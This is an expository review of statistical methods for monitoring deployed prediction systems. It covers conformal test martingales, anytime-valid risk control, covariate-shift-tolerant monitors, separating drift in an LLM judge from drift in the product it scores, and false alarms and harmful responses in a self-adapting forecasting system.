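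Testing a small change in a setting is safer than testing a large one, but it gives a less precise estimate of how strongly people react. With 10,000 applicants per group and losses of 0 or 1 that average 0.1, the difference in average loss between two groups has a standard error of 0.0042. If the groups' settings differ by 0.02, the estimated strength of the reaction has a standard error of 0.21. Increasing the gap between settings to 0.1 reduces the standard error to 0.04, but exposes one group to a much larger untested change. Even a precise estimate applies only to the settings tried so far. Applicants may ignore small changes to a cutoff but start gaming the system once they have a realistic chance of approval, and data from before that point cannot rule this out without an assumption about how smoothly people react. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow a user to estimate $\beta$ from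 data, but their theorem still requires a true upper bound.

The transition between populations is easier to handle if people react one by one. Li and colleagues bound the risk of a new setting by $\alpha$ both before and after the reaction. If some applicants have fully reacted and the rest not at all, the risk is a weighted average of the before and after risks, so it is also at most $\alpha$. The argument fails if people overreact at first, for example by rushing to apply before the rules change again.

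Calibrating too early causes another problem. Suppose only half the applicants have reacted to a step of 0.1 when the lender collects its next sample. The remaining reaction can increase the risk by up to $0.05\gamma$, and the allowance for the next step does not include this increase. The lender therefore needs to know both how strongly people react and how long they take.

A lemma by Mahrous and Di Pietro bounds the coverage of prediction sets just after retraining, when the only calibration data come from the population that the old predictor produced. Coverage in the new population is at least $1-\alpha$ minus $L$ times the distance between the old and new predictors. If $L=0.5$, raising the forecast from 5% to 7.5% would leave coverage at most 1.25 points below $1-\alpha$.

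A complete method would need to estimate the reaction while relaxing its settings, and take steps small enough to allow for error in that estimate. It would also need to use data efficiently, since all the methods here calibrate only on cases collected under the latest predictor or margin. Cherenson and Panagou propose, as future work, reusing older data and developing guarantees that let the user decide during deployment when to update.

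## Monitoring a deployed system and deciding when to act

Deciding when to update a deployed system means checking its results repeatedly and acting when they look bad. Ordinary significance tests are unsuited to this because their 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test on a sample of a size fixed in advance. A hospital that tests fresh, independent data every day at the 5% level has a 51% chance of a false alarm within two weeks ($1-0.95^{14}$) and is almost certain to have one within a year.

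Testing all the data since launch only delays the problem. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the delivery company's excess of misses keeps returning to about $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard errors as the number of parcels $n$ grows. This level rises extremely slowly but without limit, so the excess eventually crosses any fixed cutoff, even if the true miss rate never changes.

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, ran seven common drift detectors with their default settings on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 stable observations before a change. Four raised a false alarm in more than 89% of streams, two did so in 6.0% and 9.2%, and ADWIN did so in 0.9%. Farran's own monitor, whose false-alarm guarantee has no time limit, raised one in 3.8%. ADWIN also detected abrupt changes faster, after 27 observations on average, compared with 77 for Farran's monitor. But its 0.9%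 was measured over 2,500 observations, and its theory limits false alarms within one window of data, not over a whole stream.

### Evidence that stays valid however often one looks

A test martingale measures evidence as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and, before each observation, places a bet that is fair if nothing has changed. The gambler can't go into debt. If $M_t$ is the wealth after $t$ observations and nothing has changed, Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that

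$$\mathbb P\big(M_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some } t\big)\ \le\ \alpha.$$

To see why, let $\alpha=0.05$ and suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha=20$. Every bet is fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1. Wealth can't be negative, so if the gambler had more than a 1/20 chance of reaching 20, the expected wealth would exceed 1. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check.

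A conformal test martingale bets on the ranks of scores. The conformal p-value of the $t$-th score is

$$p_t=\frac{\#\{i\le t:S_i>S_t\}+U_t\,\#\{i\le t:S_i=S_t\}}{t},$$

where $U_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A score that is unusually high for its time has a small p-value. If the scores are exchangeable, each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, by the rank argument for conformal prediction. The p-values are also independent of each other, because the order of the earlier scores carries no information about the rank of the next one.

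A fair bet on a uniform p-value is any non-negative function that averages 1 between 0 and 1. One choice is $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$, which multiplies the wealth by 5 at $p=0.01$, leaves it unchanged at $p=0.25$ and halves it at $p=1$. Two p-values of 0.01 raise the wealth from 1 to 5 and then to 25, past the alarm level of 20. The best bet depends on the kind of change that will occur, which is not known in advance, so monitors usually split the wealth among several bets, and the combined bet is still fair.

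Detection can be slow if the change comes late, because on stable data this bet lowers the logarithm of the wealth by 0.19 per observation on average. After 1,000 stable observations, the wealth is typically around $e^{-193}$, and it would take 122 consecutive p-values of 0.01 to reach 20. Farran's monitor reserves a share $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$ of the initial wealth for betting that starts at time $\tau$. The share for a start right after the 1,000th observation is about one millionth, so it has to grow by a factor of 20 million to reach 20, which takes only 11 consecutive p-values of 0.01.

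The signal of a change also weakens over time, because the new scores join the comparison set. If every score after the change is higher than all 1,000 scores before it, the first new p-value is below 0.001, but the hundredth can be as high as 0.09 and the thousandth as high as 0.5. A monitor that doesn't detect a change early may therefore never detect it.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that, with standard constructions, the delay in detecting a change can be proportional to the length of the stable period before it. For monitors that control the average run length (the expected time to a false alarm), the standard delay can grow like the square root of the run length, whereas new constructions have a delay close to the logarithm of the run length divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions.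 With a run length of one million and a divergence of 0.1, the square root is 1,000 and the logarithm divided by the divergence is about 138. These results are asymptotic and require independent observations.

### Recalibrating at times the data chose

An alarm often leads to recalibration, at a time that depends on the data. The sample size also depends on the data when an engineer collects expensive calibration cases until the intervals look narrow enough. Stopping at that point favours samples with a low threshold, and the ordinary guarantee no longer applies because it assumes a fixed sample size.

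*Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla, 2026) requires 90% coverage at any stopping time, including the worst one an analyst could pick. The paper shows that this is equivalent to requiring that the lowest coverage along the sequence of prediction sets averages at least 90%. In simulations with 100,000 observations, the lowest coverage of split conformal prediction averaged 83.8%. The paper's method, which picks a slightly higher quantile at each step, averaged 89.0%, just short of the target.

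Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, aim for a stronger statement. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk of the current setting must be at most $\alpha$ at every calibration size $n$ simultaneously. Their method deploys the least cautious setting whose average calibration loss is at most $\alpha-\gamma_n$. For losses between 0 and 1 and $\alpha\le 1/2$, the safety margin is

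$$\gamma_n=1.44\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,h_n}{n}},\qquad h_n=2\ln\!\big(\log_2(n/m)+1\big)+\ln\frac{\pi^2}{6\delta},$$

where $m$ is the first sample size at which the margin is no larger than $\alpha$. With $\alpha=\delta=0.1$, $m$ is 53, and the sets contain every answer until then. The table compares how many misses each kind of guarantee allows among the calibration cases at a target miss rate of 10%. The middle column uses an exact binomial test.

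| Calibration cases | Guarantee on average | 90% confidence, one fixed time | 90% confidence, all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 87 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 961 | 884 |

Being able to recalibrate at any time therefore requires a large extra margin with 100 cases and a modest one with 10,000. Most of this extra margin is unavoidable in the long run. Hultberg and colleagues prove for missed answers that if a predetermined margin shrinks faster than $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, the risk will exceed $\alpha$ at some sample size with probability one. The usual margins for a single fixed time shrink faster than this.

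Both methods assume independent draws from one distribution, so they protect a company that recalibrates often only while that distribution stays the same. (Hultberg and colleagues also treat a shift between calibration and deployment, but only when the likelihood-ratio weights are known.) After a change in the distribution, the company would have to discard its old cases and start again, with a new $\delta$ for each restart.

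### Telling harmless shifts from harmful ones

A standard conformal test martingale tests exchangeability, so it also reacts to harmless shifts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to tolerate mild covariate shift. It computes each p-value as a weighted share, with each earlier score weighted by its estimated likelihood ratio. The test's hypothesis is now that outcomes depend on inputs as before and that the estimated weights are correct.

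A second martingale monitors only the inputs, and the main one starts without weights. When the input monitor crosses a threshold, the system starts estimating weights and uses them in both the main monitor and the prediction sets. Which monitors react suggests what kind of shift has occurred. If only the input monitor reacts, the shift is mild and the weights have corrected for it. If only the main monitor reacts, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both react, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too extreme to correct. However, a moderate change in the inputs combined with a change in the relation would give the same pattern, so the third diagnosis is less certain than the second.

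In one test on medical expenditure data, a shift in the inputs raised the coverage of the unweighted intervals, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted martingale did not, and the weighted intervals became narrower. On images with added brightness, the weighted monitor raised no alarm under mild or medium corruption but did under severe corruption.

The researchers also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets. The weighted martingale detected the change after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for an earlier method that tracks the miss rate with a similar guarantee. The advantage mostly disappeared when both methods controlled only the average run length, with delays of 102, 156 and 143 observations for the weighted martingale and 111, 154 and 193 for the earlier method.

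Ville's inequality relies on the p-values being independent, and the first four versions of the paper stated that they are independent for any data if the weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while reviewing the theory with an AI model, Claude Opus 5. The fifth version gives a counterexample with three observations and adds the condition that each new observation may depend on the earlier values but not on their order. This condition holds for the covariate-shift hypothesis in their experiments, but it fails for many time series, where the next value depends more on yesterday's value than on last month's. The guarantee also assumes the estimated weights are exact, and how errors in them affect the false-alarm rate is an open question.

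### Separating drift in a model from drift in its judge

Companies often use one language model, the judge, to score another's answers. If the average score falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter, for instance because its provider changed the version. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes these two causes using anchors, a fixed set of answers that humans have already scored.

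The main configuration uses a fixed set of 200 human-scored items, called anchors. After every five new items, the current judge rescores one random anchor, and a test martingale tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human one. A change in the product cannot affect this gap, because the anchors never change. A separate main monitor tracks product quality, using the strong judge on about 30% of new items and a cheaper one on all of them. The system attributes a change to the judge if the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor does or within a guard window afterwards. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product.

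Li compared the anchor martingale with the common practice of repeating a z-test on a rolling window after every observation, at the 5% level. On streams of 1,200 items without drift, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with assistant answers and 67% with summaries. The anchor martingale raised one in 3% of runs on both, where its permitted rate was 10%. A classical detector calibrated on 60 drift-free streams raised false alarms in 8% and 3% of runs, but it detected a real version change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs with assistant answers. The anchor martingale detected that change in all 60 runs with assistant answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries.

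That change made the judge more lenient. The main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge could not have made the product look worse, and the test gives little evidence about whether the system can tell a change in the judge from a change in the product. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test. With a guard window of 50 items, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 91 of 120 runs with assistant answers. With a window of 300, it did so in 110 of those runs and in all 120 runs with summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores more. The wider window delays the verdict when the product is at fault.

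The anchor check must also detect changes faster than the main monitor. In simulations of a strict judge with only 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the system wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs. When the judge and the product both get worse, the rule is designed to attribute the problem to the judge, so the team has to check the product again after repairing the judge.

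The guarantee requires the exact average gap of the original judge. Li obtains it from stored scores, which works if the judge always gives the same answer the same score. If repeated scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a baseline from one pass over 200 anchors has an error of about 0.007. A monitor that runs for long enough will eventually detect that error and signal that the judge has changed when it hasn't.

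### A monitor on a model that updates itself

Li's anchors are fixed and chosen at random, which makes a fair bet possible. A self-correcting forecasting system has neither advantage, because its errors depend on each other and on its own updates. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested a conformal test martingale in such a system, and *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed up with controls that isolate the causes.

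Both studies use three frozen pretrained models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, to forecast the next 96 steps of a series. An adapter corrects the forecasts using a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates from noisy data, which learns a slope and an intercept for each step. The score is the sum of the 96 squared errors, each divided by the variance the filter predicts. The monitor compares each score with the latest 250 and splits its bets among 19 functions of the form $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, then resets the wealth to 1.

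On independent synthetic scores, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, which is within the 5% limit. On five real series covering transformer temperatures, weather, electricity and traffic, it raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms in each of 135 runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, we would expect at most about seven of those runs to have any alarm, by Ville's inequality. The 135 runs are far from independent, because they combine three versions of the system, three forecasting models and three random seeds on the same five series.

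Some of the alarms on the real series may have been justified, because the series may contain real changes. The synthetic controls are more informative because any alarm on data without drift is false. When Han and Qu ran the complete system on artificial data without drift, it raised an alarm in all 60 runs.

### Where the false alarms came from

Part of the explanation is the reuse of labels. In the main experiments, the system receives the full 96-step outcome of each forecast and then moves forward one step, so consecutive outcomes share 95 of their 96 values. Even with a perfect model of the noise, the scores are then moving sums,

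$$s_i=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{j=0}^{95}\eta_{i+j}^2,$$

where the $\eta$ are independent noise values with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two scores $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $(96-k)/96$ for $k$ up to 96, and zero beyond that. Neighbouring scores thus have a correlation of 0.99 and distant ones have none, while exchangeable scores would need the same correlation for every pair.

One large noise value raises 96 scores in a row, and the monitor counts each as new evidence. At $p=0.2$, which is unremarkable for a single score, the bet $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$ multiplies the wealth by only 1.12. But 27 such p-values in a row, which independent scores would almost never produce, raise the wealth above 20.

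Han and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with a correct noise model and no drift. They used the textbook martingale, which compares each score with all earlier ones and never restarts. With fresh noise for every forecast, it crossed the alarm level in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on the random numbers that break ties. With overlapping labels and nothing else changed, it crossed in 58 or 59. When the adapter was also learning, the martingale crossed in 1 or 2 runs without overlap and 54 or 55 with it.

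Learning was a separate cause of false alarms in the drift-free system, which had raised alarms in all 60 runs. The adapter was still estimating the noise variance, and the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1 as the estimate converged. Each new score was therefore higher than most earlier ones, which a rank-based test flags as drift. Holding the noise estimate fixed reduced the number of runs with an alarm to between 1 and 3 of 60, and warming up for 2,000 steps instead of 500 reduced it to zero.

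But neither cause fully explains the alarms on the real series, because the forecast errors there are dependent to begin with. With the noise estimate fixed, the monitor still raised an alarm in all 45 runs. The errors of the frozen models, without any adapter, also crossed the level in all 45 runs, or in 39 when Han and colleagues rescaled them by their recent size. When they scored a single forecast step at a time, which removes the direct overlap, the errors crossed the level in 21 to 90 of 90 runs, depending on the step.

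A higher alarm level does not help much. The textbook martingale still crossed a level of 100 million in 80 of 90 runs. Han and Qu also replaced the monitor with e-detectors, which control the average run length, and these raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every level tested.

### What spacing out the observations repaired

If the monitor uses only every 96th forecast, the outcomes no longer overlap. In the simulation with a correct noise model, the remaining scores are independent and Ville's inequality applies again. Using fewer scores would by itself reduce the number of alarms, so Han and colleagues compared the spaced scores with an equal number of consecutive ones. The spaced scores crossed the level in 0.9% of comparisons and the consecutive ones in 73.5%.

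On the real series, the corresponding figures were 3.2% and 63.1%. When outcomes arrived with a realistic delay of 96 steps, they were 4.4% and 67.3%. This is a large improvement, but no theorem supports it, because observations 96 steps apart can still depend on each other. For the weather series alone, 13% and 19% of the spaced sequences crossed.

In live use, spacing reduced the number of runs with an alarm from all 45 to 11 without the delay and 10 with it. Most of this reduction came from the monitor having 96 times fewer chances to raise an alarm, since the number of alarms per score fell by only 42% without the delay and 17% with it. Spacing also makes the monitor slower to react. The shortest series has 12,922 steps, which leaves about 135 scores for the whole test, and no early score can have a very small p-value on average when there are so few others to compare it with.

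### How the automatic response caused damage

After each alarm, the system made the adapter learn faster, on the assumption that the world had changed. It quadrupled the filter's uncertainty about its current corrections (a "soft reset"), temporarily increased the expected rate of change tenfold, and set the rate at which old data lose influence to a fixed value.

A Kalman filter moves further towards new data when its current estimate is more uncertain. For a single correction with variance 1 and noise with variance 9, it moves $1/(1+9)$, or 10%, of the way towards each observation. If a soft reset raises the correction's variance to 4, the filter moves $4/(4+9)$, or 31%, of the way. The larger step is useful after a lasting change, but harmful if the next observation is a one-off extreme.

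The weather series contains such an event at step 18,536. In the steps before it, the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, so the response never had time to fade. For TimesFM 2.5, the squared error at the event was about 115,500 with the monitor and 9,800 without it. The average over the whole series rose from 0.36 to between 2.57 and 3.06. For the other two models, the error grew so large that the researchers' safety limit ended all six runs.

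The soft reset alone reproduced the failure. Across all series and levels of data corruption, the full system hit the safety limit in 60 of 450 runs, and in 1 of 450 after Han and colleagues removed the reset. These runs used immediate feedback, which reveals the next 96 steps as soon as the forecast is made and is impossible in practice. With a realistic delay, the full system failed in 2 of 450 runs, and removing the reset did not reduce that number. Even so, the response raised the average error on the uncorrupted weather series to 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the adapter alone.

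The most useful part of the system was limiting the influence of extreme errors, which made the adapter much more robust to isolated false labels and didn't require a martingale. A fixed cutoff did this well, but it treated a median of 34% of ordinary observations as extreme instead of the intended 0.1%, and it failed when labels were wrong for long stretches.

### How adaptation hid lasting changes

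A monitor that raises too many alarms can still miss the changes that matter. When Han and colleagues added a lasting shift to the labels, the adapter adjusted to it within 96 steps, and both its errors and the scores that the monitor used returned to normal. The adapter is meant to do this if the shift is real, but if a sensor has failed, the adapter has learned the fault and the monitor's scores no longer show it.

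The frozen model does not learn, so its errors stay large after a shift. Its scores were still 14 to 17 times their normal level about 2,000 steps after the shift. An e-detector on the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps of the shift in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the 45 matching runs without a shift. The same detector on the adapter's errors raised no alarms, with or without a shift. Because the data are dependent, even this detector has no valid false-alarm guarantee.

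Under two realistic kinds of feedback, the adapter also had a higher error than the frozen model in 29 of 30 combinations of model and series. A different published adapter, ORCA, improved the forecasts on all 12 combinations outside the weather series, so the poor result does not apply to all adapters. The evidence on self-monitoring comes from five series, one family of adapters and mostly one forecast length. It shows that the guarantee can fail completely in a plausible system, but not how often it fails in others.

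### Checks before relying on a monitor

Han and Qu recommend running the deployed code itself on data without drift. The monitor in their study passed a test on independent scores but failed when the complete system produced the scores, so independent scores alone are a weak check. The test should therefore use the same model, updates, delays and overlapping labels as the deployment. If none of 60 runs raises an alarm, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence, which barely supports a claim that it is below 5%. A test on artificial data covers only the kinds of dependence that its designers included.

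Keeping a frozen copy of the original model running takes few resources. The copy provides a signal that adaptation cannot erase and a way to check whether adaptation helps. This comparison has to use the feedback that will be available in deployment. In these studies, the adapter beat the frozen model in 12 of 15 combinations when it received outcomes immediately, but that result may not hold when outcomes arrive late.

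The response to an alarm needs to be tested separately from the detector. One can trigger it on ordinary data at random times, and several times in quick succession, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Testing each part of the response alone also helps, as with the soft reset. If the response does harm when nothing is wrong, a valid 5% bound on false alarms limits how often that harm occurs but not how large it is.

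### Valid alarms under dependence and self-adaptation

How to monitor a system that adapts to dependent data, with valid limits on both false alarms and the harm they cause, is an open question. One way to monitor without assuming exchangeability is to bet directly on misses. For a target miss rate of 10%, the monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 after each miss and by 0.8 after each hit. At the target rate, the expected factor is $0.1\times2.8+0.9\times0.8=1$, so Ville's inequality holds under any dependence, provided that each prediction set misses with probability at most 10% given everything observed before. Three misses in a row raise the wealth from 1 to about 22.

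Correlated errors make misses cluster, so the monitor may raise an alarm even if coverage is 90% over the year and the operator would accept the clusters. The operator must also know each outcome before placing the next bet. With a 96-step forecast, this is possible only if the bets are far apart. A useful test would have to allow for the usual clustering and still detect a lasting loss of coverage, but defining the usual clustering requires some assumption about the series.

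The harm from wrong alarms is easier to limit if the response is simple. Suppose each response can add at most 5 units of loss, and the system allows at most one response per 1,000 rounds. Wrong alarms then add at most about 0.005 units per round in the long run, whether or not the detector's assumptions hold. Switching to the frozen model for a fixed period might have such a limit on added loss if losses are bounded. A soft reset does not, because its effect depends on the data that arrive next and can persist in the adapter's state.

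Han and colleagues tried pausing the adapter for 480 steps after an alarm, and in one version they used the frozen model's forecasts during the pause. This protected against corrupted labels but slowed adaptation to real changes. A detector that uses only errors cannot distinguish between these cases, because a failed sensor and a real change can produce the same errors. Distinguishing them would require outside information, such as a second sensor or a few hand-checked labels, and neither study tests how much would be enough.
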